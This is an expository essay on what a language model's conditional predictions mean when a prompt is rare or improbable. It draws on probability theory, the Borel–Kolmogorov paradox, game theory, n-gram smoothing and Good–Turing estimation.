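# Conditioning a predictor on events it considers almost impossible

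## Conditional probability and what a language model does with a prompt

Given the opening of a document, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A program produces a continuation by drawing one of these, adding it to the document and repeating. A language model is one example of a *predictor*, meaning any system that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what it has been shown. The opening that the user supplies is the *prompt*, and it can contain any text. A user can type the first lines of a newspaper dated 2050, or the abstract of a paper that proves a theorem nobody has proved. The model will produce a continuation even if the texts it learned from contain nothing similar. This matters to anyone who wants to use such models to simulate situations that have never occurred, because the continuation can be equally fluent whether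 the model learned from a million similar documents or none.

### Prompts as conditions

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, a paper on the psychology of reading, gives the standard definition of a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of *tokens*. Tokens are words, characters or pieces of words, drawn from a finite set. Each string has a nonnegative probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an opening is the total probability of all the strings that begin with it. The probability of a particular next token after an opening is the probability of the opening with that token added to the end, divided by the probability of the original opening.

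This is the general formula for conditional probability, applied to text:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

In "the probability of A given E", E is the *condition*. When you roll two dice, 10 of the 36 equally likely results have a sum of at most 5, and the first die shows a 2 in 3 of those 10. So the probability that the first die shows a 2, given a sum of at most 5, is (3/36) / (10/36) = 3/10. Conditioning discards every case in which E does not hold and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1, keeping their proportions unchanged. For a language model, E is "the document begins with this prompt" and A is "the next token is a particular token".

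In practice, a neural network computes next-token probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a stored probability for every possible string. The probability of a whole string is then found by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it, including the end-of-text marker.

The formula is undefined when P(E) = 0, because it divides zero by zero. Cotterell adopts the convention that 0/0 equals 0. Every possible next token after an impossible opening, including the end marker, then gets probability zero, so the formula effectively gives no prediction.

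### Why a model always has an answer

A real language model never reaches that point. In its last step the network has produced a score for every token, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the *softmax* turns the scores z into probabilities:

probability of token k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

For three tokens with scores of 5, 2 and −3, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. The exponential of any number is positive, so even a token with a very low score gets a positive probability. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls this a "dense" distribution and explores replacements that can produce exact zeros, but the softmax is the standard choice. Cotterell adds that if a model's parameters are bounded, its next-token probabilities can't fall below some fixed positive number. The probability of a finite prompt is a product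 of these positive probabilities, so it is also positive, and the ratio formula is always defined.

A language model can give an answer that has no counterpart in the data, because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, follows fixed rules that never produce some sequences of tokens. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives a toy example in which the tokenizer always cuts "catt" into "cat" and "t", so no text ever yields "c", "at" and "t" in that order, although they spell the same thing. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) proves that the true probability of such a sequence is exactly zero and that the probability of what follows it is undefined. Trained models nevertheless give these sequences a small positive probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair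 Encodings* (2025) also points out, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A model prompted with such a sequence therefore still produces a continuation, which must be determined by something other than its true probability, since that doesn't exist.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average *log loss* over a very large collection of text. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the token probability 1/2, 10 bits if it gave 1/1024, and infinite if it gave zero. The same quantity, viewed as a property of an event rather than as a penalty, is called *surprisal*. The trained model's probabilities over texts are its *learned distribution*.

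A *base model* has had only this training. A *post-trained model* is a base model that its developers have trained further, usually to act as an assistant. They train it first on examples of instructions with good responses, and then often on human ratings of its output. Most models the public uses are post-trained. The description of a prompt as a condition on a distribution over documents fits base models best.

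Since the log loss is an average over the training text, a context that almost never occurs there adds almost nothing to it, and training does little to correct even a large error in that context. The model's predictions there then depend on *inductive bias*, which is whatever in a learning method, other than the data, determines how it generalises. Cotterell lists the architecture of the network, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the initialization (their starting values), and argues that these dominate a model trained on only as much language as a child hears. It seems reasonable to extend this argument to a model trained on trillions of tokens when a prompt gives it a context that is rare in its training text.

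Older language models counted how often words followed one another in a collection of text, which gives zero probability to any combination missing from the collection. *Smoothing* is a rule that gives probability to things never seen in the data. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, a work from the 1990s, explains why speech recognition needed it. The recognizer multiplied the probability of a sentence by the probability of the recorded sound given that sentence, so it could never choose a sentence with zero probability, however clear the recording. Smoothing usually also lowers probabilities that the counts overstate. In the same work's small example, raw counts gave "John read a book" a probability of about one in seventeen, and smoothing lowered it to about one in ten thousand. Smoothing is an explicit inductive bias that someone chose and could defend, whereas in a neural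 network the corresponding bias is spread over the whole learning method and nobody has written it down.

### Rival explanations

Bias is not the only thing that can take over. Most strange prompts have more than one possible explanation, and the continuation depends on how probability divides among the explanations. Bayes' rule governs the division, and it is easiest to use in its odds form. For two hypotheses H1 and H2,

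P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The odds between two hypotheses after taking E into account (the *posterior* odds) equal the odds before (the *prior* odds) times the ratio of E's probabilities under the two hypotheses. The rule follows from dividing the ratio formula for one hypothesis by the formula for the other, which cancels P(E).

Suppose that a collection of documents holds nine news reports for every short story, and that one document opens by stating that the Moon broke in two last night. Perhaps one news report in a billion opens like this, because of a hoax or a misprint, and one story in ten million. The prior odds of news against fiction are 9 to 1, and the opening is 1/100 as likely in a news report as in a story, so the posterior odds are 0.09. The chance that the document is a news report has dropped from 90% to about 8%. A base model that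 matches this collection will mostly continue the text as a short story, and no part of the network needs to do this calculation. If a user typed the sentence to see how newspapers would cover such an event, fiction is a *rival explanation*, a hypothesis other than the intended one that also accounts for the condition.

Make both openings a thousand times rarer and the answer stays the same, because only their ratio enters.

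### Three meanings of "near-zero probability"

People who object that a prompt has "practically zero probability" may mean any of three situations, and only one is a reason to worry about language models.

- **The probability is exactly zero.** The ratio formula then gives no answer. This happens with impossible token sequences, in the data though not in the model, and with continuous quantities, such as the exact position of a random point on a globe.
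- **The text is long.** Take 200 tokens of ordinary prose, at a surprisal of 2 bits each. The passage as a whole has probability 2^-400, which is less than 1 in 10^120. Nothing is odd about it. Any particular page of prose is about this improbable, for the same reason that any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is. The tiny factor sits in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio formula and cancels, and a network that computes next-token probabilities directly never has to divide by it.
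- **The text is improbable under the hypothesis that the user intends.** Here either a rival explanation accounts for the prompt better, as with the broken Moon, or the model has so little relevant training text under any hypothesis that its inductive bias supplies the answer.

The total probability of a prompt cannot distinguish a long text from a strange one. Forty tokens at 10 bits each have a probability of 2^-400, and so do 400 tokens at 1 bit each. Dividing the log probability by the length helps somewhat, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) did this in *Shades of Zero* to compare phrases of different lengths in an experiment on impossible events. But an ordinary text can still have a low probability per token. Each unpredictable digit in a telephone directory takes more than 3 bits, yet a page of the directory is still unmistakably that. We therefore need to compare the probability of the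 prompt under the intended hypothesis with its probability under the rival hypotheses, and consider how much data each probability is based on.

### Observing a text and knowing a fact

In the Moon example, the condition E was "a document opens with this sentence", not "the Moon broke in two". Someone who wants to simulate an event usually means to condition on the event itself, but a prompt can only supply text, and a text can exist for many reasons besides being true.

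Wagner and Abend (2025) base their analysis in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* on this gap. They treat a text as the output of an agent with beliefs and aims, who may report faithfully, leave out the obvious, guess or deceive. From this they derive three distributions that people tend to confuse. The *completion distribution* covers what people write after a given opening, the *event distribution* covers what happens in the world, and the *response distribution* covers what someone trying to give the best answer would reply.

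A biased coin shows how the three distributions differ. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the event distribution is 60% heads and 40% tails. The completion distribution can lean further towards heads, because writers tend to make imaginary coins land that way. Somebody who must guess an unseen toss and wants to be right as often as possible should always answer heads, so the response distribution puts all its probability on heads. A model trained to give good answers would therefore be right never to answer "tails", and a reader who took its output probability for the coin's bias would be badly wrong. Wagner and Abend find this mistake in several published studies of whether models' output probabilities match how often the models are right.

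For base models, the relevant gap is between what people write and what is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They also consider how a model would answer whether the Earth is flat or round. If its answers matched the frequencies of opinion in a survey of American adults, it would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. The completion distribution matches the event distribution only if the training data consist entirely of faithful reports, which they don't outside toy settings.

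The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it assumes one stable distribution behind all text, which it acknowledges is probably an oversimplification. The point about conditions does not depend on that assumption, only on the fact that people write things for reasons other than their being true. The analysis also shows that a user can help by adding material that the intended kind of author would be more likely to have produced than the rivals would, which raises the ratio on the right-hand side of the odds form. On Wagner and Abend's account, worked examples placed before a question do this.

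### Can the probabilities tell the improbable from the impossible?

All this would be easier to manage if a model's probabilities at least ranked unusual events above impossible ones, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Hu and colleagues wrote 70 openings such as "chilling a drink using" and gave each a probable ending ("ice"), an improbable one ("snow"), an impossible one ("fire") and an inconceivable one ("yesterday"). The average surprisal of the endings rose in that order in all five neural language models they tested, which ranged from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. A baseline that relied on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the neural models were doing more than looking up which phrases had occurred. The models also separated the categories more finely than human participants did. When people rated how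 likely the events were on a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 5.0 for impossible events and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2024), the two models tested did not clearly distinguish endings that involve magic from inconceivable ones.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, using pairs of sentences in which the impossible sentence contained the word more closely associated with the context. For example, a car can be given a parking ticket by an explorer but not by a brake, even though "brake" is more closely associated with cars. None of the base models they tested did better than chance on such pairs, and on average the models gave the impossible sentence the higher probability more than half the time. In a family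 of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy never rose above chance during training, regardless of size. The test set is small (154 English pairs) and covers only one type of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living one can.

I think the two results are compatible, because Hu and colleagues compared averages over everyday phrases, while Michaelov and colleagues looked for cases where relying on word association would fail.

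The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues compared averages over everyday phrases, while Michaelov and colleagues looked for cases where relying on word association would fail.

The distinction seems clearer in the network's internal state than in its output. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded that state, a long list of numbers, at the full stop of paired sentences from different categories. They averaged the differences between the pairs to get a direction that separates, for example, impossible sentences from probable ones. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, a new sentence's position along such a direction classified it as well as its probability did, or much better. This held even for adversarial pairs, including some from the collection that Michaelov and colleagues used. The results were much less clear in smaller models.

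In that study, everyone in a group of participants accepted that a person can stay awake for 5 hours, and 5% accepted 5 years. Lepori and colleagues tried to predict these answers from a model with 9 billion parameters. Their predictions from the sentences' probabilities were 0.59 for 5 hours and 0.60 for 5 years. Their predictions from the model's internal directions were 0.94 and 0.25. So a base model's internal directions can indicate that a prompt describes something impossible even when the probability it gives the prompt barely does, which makes a sentence's probability weak evidence of whether the event it describes is far-fetched.

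## A point on a globe: conditioning on an event of probability zero

Someone picks a point at random on a perfectly round globe, so that equal areas are equally likely to contain it, and tells you that it lies on the great circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the 180° meridian. How likely is it to be within 30 degrees of the equator? A line has no area, so the condition has probability zero and the ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. The question still has two good answers, 1/3 and 1/2. This is called the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, after Émile Borel, who raised the problem, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who discussed it in the 1933 book that gave probability its modern axioms.

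### Two derivations

A great circle is the largest circle you can draw on a sphere, and the equator is one. The points within a small distance ε of the equator form a band of constant width. Turning the globe on its axis moves the band onto itself, so equal ranges of longitude hold equal shares of its area. This is true however narrow the band is, so as ε shrinks to zero the point becomes uniformly distributed along the equator. Any great circle becomes an equator if you tilt the globe, so the point should be uniform along the Greenwich circle too. On each half of that circle, the stretch within 30 degrees of the real equator takes up 60 degrees out of 180, so the answer is 1/3.

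Now approach the circle by longitude instead. The points whose longitude is within ε of 0° form a wedge, like the peel on a segment of an orange, which is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles. On a globe of radius 1, with ε in radians, the part of the wedge between latitudes φ1 and φ2 has this area:

2ε × (sin φ2 − sin φ1)

The whole wedge has area 4ε, so the share of it between the two latitudes is (sin φ2 − sin φ1)/2. This share does not depend on ε, so it stays the same as the wedge shrinks to a line. The density at latitude φ is (cos φ)/2. Between −30 and 30 degrees, the share is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1/2. The wedge around 180° gives the same result.

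Simulating a million random points on the globe shows where the two answers differ. About 11,100 of the points lie within 1 degree of longitude of the circle, and half of those are within 30 degrees of the equator. About 17,450 lie within 1 degree of arc of the circle, and a third of those are within 30 degrees of the equator. The two samples have nearly the same number of points near the equator (about 5,600 and 5,800), but the second has about twice as many nearer the poles, because the wedges of longitude narrow there while the band of arc keeps its width.

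We can also use shapes other than these two. If the region around the circle is wider in some places than in others and keeps its proportions as it shrinks, the limiting density is proportional to its width, so we can get any smooth positive density by choosing the region.

### Four responses

Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, quotes Kolmogorov's verdict that conditional probability "with regard to an isolated hypothesis whose probability equals 0 is inadmissible". Kolmogorov instead conditions on a whole family of events at once, such as all the possible longitudes. A rule that assigns a distribution of latitudes to every longitude is acceptable if averaging over all the longitudes gives back the original distribution on the globe. The cosine rule meets this condition, but the uniform rule does not. Half of the globe's surface lies within 30 degrees of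 the equator, while the uniform rule puts only 1/3 of each meridian's probability there, so the average is also 1/3.

So the cosine distribution seems right, but only for the family of meridians as a whole. If you keep it on all the other meridians and use the uniform distribution on Greenwich's, the average doesn't change, because a single meridian contributes nothing to it. Kolmogorov's condition fixes the answer only up to sets of probability zero, and the meridian we asked about is such a set.

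How much this matters depends on what you want conditional probabilities for. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran reviews their uses in belief updating, measures of evidence, decision theory and the study of causes, and finds that the things people condition on there always form a *partition*, meaning a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The meridians form a partition if you ignore the poles, but the great circles don't, because any two of them cross and every point lies on infinitely many. So we can't treat "the point lies on this great circle" as an instrument's reading until we know what other readings were possible. I think this is the best diagnosis of the paradox, but it doesn't give a conditional probability to someone who has been told only that sentence.

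The physicist E. T. Jaynes would ask that person how they found out. In a passage quoted in Jacobs (2021), *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, he argues that "the only safe procedure is to pass to an explicitly defined limit". Suppose a receiver reports the point's longitude, rounded to a small fraction of a degree. The true condition is then a thin wedge with positive probability, and the cosine distribution is right. If a cable runs along the circle and detects anything that lands within a kilometre, the true condition is a thin band, and the uniform distribution is right. On this view, the apparent paradox comes from an incomplete description of what someone observed. This approach works well when there is an instrument. If there isn't one, whoever does the calculation has to choose the limit, and the distribution on the globe gives no reason to prefer either.

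Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi instead treated conditional probability as the basic notion, rather than defining it as a ratio. Hájek (2003) argues for this in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*. Suppose you learn that a die landed on an odd number, so your probability for an even number drops to 0. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, is surely still 1, but the ratio formula leaves it undefined. Hájek also asks, for Borel's globe, how probable it is that the point is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator. He considers 1/2 obvious, and he notes that reaching it by a limit requires first excluding strips that are wide in the west and narrow in the east.

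His example avoids the difficulty, though, because bands and wedges both give 1/2, wherever on the equator you put the wedges' poles. They give different answers to the question about 30 degrees, and taking conditional probability as basic doesn't settle which to use. The axioms do constrain the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator, given that it is on the meridian and within 60 degrees. That probability must be 1/2 if the distribution on the meridian is uniform and 0.577 if it is the cosine distribution. But both systems are consistent, so somebody still has to choose between them.

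Giving the equator an *infinitesimal* probability would avoid the zero. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. Half of the equator's probability would lie in the western hemisphere, so the ratio formula would give 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can specify which infinitesimal this is. Infinitesimals exist only in non-standard models of the real numbers, and no description picks out a single one of these many models.

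### Limits inside computer programs

Jacobs uses infinitesimals that escape this objection because they are only a form of bookkeeping. They are used in *probabilistic programming*, where a programmer writes a statistical model as a program that draws random values and has "observe" statements for the data. A continuous measurement has probability zero of taking any exact value, so most such languages use its probability density instead.

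One of Jacobs's programs draws a person's height from a normal distribution with mean 1.7 metres. It then flips a coin, and on heads it observes a noisy measurement of 2.0 metres. Jacobs ran it and got an average height of about 1.81 metres. When he rewrote it in centimetres, the average was about 170 instead of 181. A density has units (here "per metre"), and the program was adding densities to plain probabilities, so changing the units changed how much the measurement counted.

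The correct answer here is 1.7 metres. The program accepts every trial on tails, but on heads it should accept only trials in which the measurement is exactly 2.0, which has probability zero. The whole condition therefore has probability 1/2, so the ratio formula works and the measurement does not affect the answer.

Jacobs replaces the exact value with an interval whose width is a multiple of ε, and writes weights as rε^n, where r is an ordinary number. In a sum, only the term with the lowest power of ε counts. A trial with the observation has a weight proportional to ε, a trial without it has a weight of 1, and the program gives 1.7 metres whatever units it uses. The programmer must state the widths of the intervals, which in effect builds Jaynes's advice into the language.

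In an October 2026 paper, Saad argues that this doesn't produce conditional distributions. The wedges can illustrate the proof. Suppose the limits of the shares belonged to a single probability distribution. The meridian has no area, so its share of every wedge is zero, and its limiting probability is also zero. But each wedge contains all the narrower ones, so its limiting probability is 1. A distribution that gives probability 1 to every wedge in a shrinking sequence must also give probability 1 to their intersection, the meridian, which contradicts the meridian's limiting probability of zero.

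The cosine density is still a valid distribution over latitudes, and it agrees with the limit for every range of latitudes. The contradiction appears only if you also take limits for regions like the meridian itself. Saad accepts that limits make sense when the condition comes from one fixed measured quantity, such as longitude.

His other complaint seems to me the stronger one. Consider a program that observes a height on heads and a weight on tails. If the model gives the two readings densities m1 and m2, and the programmer gives the intervals relative widths w1 and w2, the probability of heads comes out as

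w1·m1 / (w1·m1 + w2·m2)

When the densities are equal, equal widths give 50%, and making the weight interval nine times wider gives 10%. The model doesn't determine which widths to use. Saad also proves that no single measured quantity could generate this program's conditions for all possible readings, because the conditions, like great circles, overlap without coinciding. He proposes that the programmer declare the measured quantity in advance. The conditional distributions then only have to average back to the original one, as in Kolmogorov's definition. If X is normal with mean 0 and X² is observed to be 4, this method gives +2 and −2 a probability of 1/2 each, whereas a careless use of densities gives each a "probability" of 2.

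### Moves that nobody was supposed to make

Economists ran into the same gap in game theory. Suppose 90% of sellers in a market are reliable, and buyers are certain that every seller, reliable or not, will offer a guarantee. If a seller then offers none, buyers can't use Bayes' rule to work out how likely that seller is to be unreliable. They gave this event probability zero, so the rule yields 0/0.

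The answer also determines whether sellers keep offering guarantees. If buyers would take a missing guarantee as a sign of unreliability, they would pay very little, so sellers will go on offering guarantees. If buyers would stick with 10%, sellers can save money by dropping the guarantee, so they will stop offering it. Players may avoid a move because of what others would believe if they made it. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, therefore require a solution of a game to specify the players' beliefs at every point where someone might have to decide, including points that the expected play never reaches.

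They require beliefs to be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when every player makes every possible move with some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero. If all sellers in the market forget the guarantee with the same probability ε, a seller without one is unreliable with probability 10%. If unreliable sellers forget with probability ε and reliable ones with probability ε², the odds of unreliable to reliable are 0.1ε to 0.9ε², and the probability of unreliability goes to 100% as ε shrinks. If the two rates are swapped, it goes to 0%. The limit depends on the choice of mistake probabilities, just as it depends on the choice between wedges and bands on the globe, and in this game the requirement excludes no beliefs.

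Kreps and Wilson claimed that beliefs obtained as these limits could always be explained by some single conjecture about the opponents' strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is false.

### Bayes' rule with a threshold

All the cases so far involve a probability of exactly zero. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, deals with zero and with small positive probabilities in one rule, partly because experiments suggest that people overreact to news they thought very unlikely. His reasoner has a list of possible priors, a weight ρ(π) for each prior π on the list, and a threshold ε. The rule goes like this:

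1. Begin with the prior that has the greatest weight, and ignore the others.
2. When news A arrives, check the probability π(A) that this prior gave it. If π(A) is greater than ε, update the prior by Bayes' rule.
3. If π(A) is ε or less, go back to the list, choose the prior for which ρ(π) × π(A) is greatest, and update that one by Bayes' rule.

Ortoleva illustrates this with an investor; the numbers here are invented. The investor gives weight 0.9 to a "calm" model and 0.1 to a "turbulent" one. Under the calm model, a crash has a 1% chance, split into 0.8% for a crash with a quick recovery and 0.2% for one with a long slump. Under the turbulent model, these chances are 6% and 24%, or 30% in total. The investor starts with the calm model, and then the market crashes.

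With a threshold of 5%, the investor reconsiders the calm model, because the crash had a probability of only 1% under it. The investor compares 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the calm model with 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 for the turbulent model, switches to the turbulent model, and now expects a long slump with probability 24/30, or 80%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the investor keeps the calm model and expects a long slump with probability 0.2/1, or 20%. An ordinary Bayesian who averaged over both models from the start would arrive at 66%. With a threshold of zero, the reasoner uses Bayes' rule whenever it applies and picks a new prior only after an event of probability zero, where Bayes' rule is undefined.

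It can do so only because, for every possible piece of news, at least one prior on the list gives that news positive probability and there is a unique best choice. Ortoleva stresses that uniqueness is a substantive requirement. If the reasoner gave equal weight to every possible prior, many priors would tie after any news, and the model would be compatible with any beliefs.

Changing priors in this way breaks Bayes' rule, and a bettor who does so may accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that the possible losses are small if the changes are rare. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that when a change of regime is possible, decision makers eventually drop their old model for a completely different one.

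### But a prompt never has probability zero

A globe has uncountably many points, whereas language models deal in finite strings of tokens. The softmax gives each string a positive probability, so the ratio formula always works, but the paradox may still be relevant to these models.

Making the globe discrete shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. If we cut its surface into cells of 1 degree of latitude by 1 degree of longitude, the column of 180 cells along the Greenwich meridian has probability 1/360, so the ratio formula applies. The 60 cells nearest the equator hold half of the column's area, so the answer is 1/2. If we instead cover the region around the meridian with small tiles of equal size, laid end to end, the row along the meridian also has positive probability, but the answer is 1/3. Neither calculation divides by zero, but the answer depends on how we draw the cells.

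In a language model, the training procedure determines the cells. Kolmogorov's condition constrains conditional distributions only through an average, so you can change the distribution on one meridian without violating it. The log loss is also an average, so it doesn't constrain the predictions after an opening that is missing from the training text. The ratio formula still gives a definite answer for such an opening, but it does so by dividing two probabilities that the data hardly constrain.

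Saad's preferred method has a similar limit. Its guarantee covers almost all observations drawn from the model, but a newspaper front page from 2050 written by a user isn't drawn from the model. The user also faces a choice like the one between the wedge and the band. A wire report, a diary entry and an encyclopedia article can all describe the same unprecedented event, but each is a different condition because it comes from a different mix of authors and purposes. The event doesn't determine which description to use, so someone who asks what a model predicts "given the event" has to choose one.

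## A context with no training examples: word counts and untrained tokens

A language model that counts words predicts what follows "reading" by counting how often each word came next in its training text and dividing by the total. A counting model that looks at one preceding word is a *bigram* model, and one that looks at a longer stretch is an *n-gram* model. If "reading" never occurs in the text, every count and the total are zero, which gives 0/0, as with the line on the globe. Whoever builds the model has to supply a rule for this case, and that rule alone determines the prediction.

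### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a model must predict the next word after a word that the training text doesn't contain, and only "Kong", "glasses" and "slippers" can come next. In the training text (the counts here are invented), "Kong" occurs 700 times, "glasses" 200 times and "slippers" 100 times. "Kong" follows three different words, though nearly always "Hong". "Glasses" follows six, and "slippers" follows only "ruby".

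*Add-one smoothing* adds 1 to every count. Each of the three words then has a count of 1 and a probability of 1/3.

*Back-off* ignores the preceding word and uses overall word frequencies, which gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Chen and Goodman (1998) explain in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* that even if a text contains neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou", "the" should be a better guess after "burnish" because it is much more common than "thou".

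*Kneser–Ney smoothing* also drops the preceding word, but counts how many different words each candidate has followed. The counts are 3, 6 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The reason for counting this way is that a word that has appeared in many contexts is more likely to appear in a new one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, illustrate this with a sentence about being unable to see without one's reading ___, where the missing word is "glasses". "Kong" may be more frequent than "glasses", but it mostly occurs after "Hong", where the pair counts already predict it.

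The rules disagree only where data are scarce. Take another context that occurs 10,000 times, followed 6,000 times by "Kong", 3,000 times by "glasses" and 1,000 times by "slippers". (The Kneser–Ney row subtracts 0.75 from each of these counts and shares out what it frees.)

| Rule | Context never seen | Context seen 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5999, 0.3000, 0.1001 |
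| Back-off | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6000, 0.3000, 0.1000 |
| Kneser–Ney | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6000, 0.3001, 0.0999 |

The three models nearly agree on contexts like the second, so comparing them there gives no reason to prefer one. They agree this closely only when the counts are large compared with the vocabulary. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives an example from a collection of restaurant queries with 1,446 different words. Add-one smoothing lowered the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26 because the 1,446 added counts outnumbered the real ones.

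Data can still help you choose a rule if you hide some of it. In a 1991 experiment described by Jurafsky and Martin, Church and Gale split 44 million words of news agency text in half, counted word pairs in one half, and looked up the same pairs in the other. Pairs that occurred four times in the first half occurred 3.23 times in the second, on average. Pairs that occurred once in the first half averaged 0.448 occurrences in the second, and pairs that never occurred averaged 0.000027. For counts from 2 to 9, subtracting 0.75 nearly gives the average in the second half, which is where the figure of 0.75 comes from. Chen and Goodman also compared the main methods on hidden text. Kneser–Ney did best on word sequences with small counts, and Katz's back-off method did well on those with large counts.

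Another reason Kneser and Ney counted contexts was to make the smoothed model, averaged over all preceding words, reproduce each word's frequency in the training text. Kolmogorov imposed the same kind of condition in the globe problem. In the invented example, there are ten distinct pairs, so subtracting 0.75 from each frees 7.5 counts, 2.25 of them from the three pairs ending in "Kong". Sharing out the 7.5 by overall frequency returns 5.25 to "Kong", which is 3 too many. Sharing them out by number of contexts returns the 2.25 that were subtracted.

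As on the globe, though, the condition doesn't constrain cases with no weight in the average, such as a context that never occurs. The hidden-data test has a similar limit. Both halves of Church and Gale's text came from the same news agency, so the second half was a fair sample of what the first had missed. To test predictions about contexts that the source never produces, you need text from another source, such as text written after a model's training data ends.

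### How much probability belongs to the unseen

A second problem is estimating the total probability of unseen items, which statisticians call the *missing mass*. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found an estimate during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once.

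Chen and Goodman use a toy collection of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". It has 15 words. "Read" occurs three times, "a" and "book" each occur twice, and the other eight words each occur once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next word will be new is therefore 8/15, or 53%.

We can see why this works by hiding each of the 15 words in turn and checking whether it appears among the other 14. It does unless it occurs only once in the sample, so the hidden word is new in 8 of the 15 trials. If the words are drawn independently, the fraction of trials with a new word, averaged over many samples, equals the average missing mass of a sample one word smaller.

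The full method also adjusts the counts of things that did occur. If n_r is the number of items that occur r times, an item with count r gets the corrected count

r* = (r + 1) × n_(r+1) / n_r

In the toy collection, a word that occurs once gets 2 × 2/8 = 0.5, close to the 0.448 in the news text. A word that occurs twice gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The most common word, "read", gets 4 × 0/1 = 0, which is absurd, so practical versions smooth the n_r first or correct only the small counts.

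For large samples, the estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of unseen outcomes, has a small absolute error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states that, for n independent draws, the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−ε²n). With a million draws, the probability of an excess of one percentage point or more is at most e^(−100).

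This helps little with rare events, since an error of one percentage point is enormous when the event has probability one in a billion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass is accurate in relative terms for every distribution. The theory also covers only the total, so the estimate of 53% can't be used to tell one unseen word from another or to predict what would come after any of them.

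Almost every page of prose in any collection occurs there only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next page will be new is close to 100%. Long prompts are therefore usually new, just as they usually have low probability. A prompt's novelty matters less than how much the model's training on other contexts constrains its predictions for that prompt.

### What a low average loss guarantees

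The training objective gives only a weak constraint, and you can calculate how weak. Let p be the true distribution over documents and q the learned one. Let ε be the amount by which the average log loss of q exceeds that of p on documents drawn from p. This excess is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from p to q:

D(p‖q) = sum over documents x of p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x)) = ε

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Let E be a condition, such as "the document begins with this prompt".

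1. For a document x in which E holds, p(x) = p(E) × p(x|E), and the same is true of q. So log(p(x)/q(x)) is the sum of log(p(E)/q(E)) and log(p(x|E)/q(x|E)).
2. Do the same for documents in which E doesn't hold, and add everything up. The total divergence splits into three parts: the divergence over whether E holds, p(E) times the divergence given E, and (1 − p(E)) times the divergence given not-E.
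3. None of the parts can be negative, so the second can't exceed the total: p(E) × (divergence given E) ≤ ε.
4. Divide by p(E): the divergence given E is at most ε/p(E).

Suppose a model is within 0.1 nats per document of the true distribution, and E has probability 10^−6. The limit is then 0.1/10^−6 = 100,000 nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would lose about 10.8 nats per token, or 10,800 nats on a 1,000-token document. So the limit is about nine times too loose to rule out a model that does worse than uniform guessing whenever E holds. It can rule out such a model only when E occurs in more than about one document in 108,000.

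The assumed ε is also optimistic. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.1 nats is only 0.0001 nats per token, and real models are almost certainly much further than that from the true distribution of text.

The limit cannot be improved without more assumptions, because a predictor can match the true distribution outside E while its excess loss given E reaches the limit. Its average excess loss is then exactly ε. The same holds for idealised predictors, including ones that weigh every computable hypothesis.

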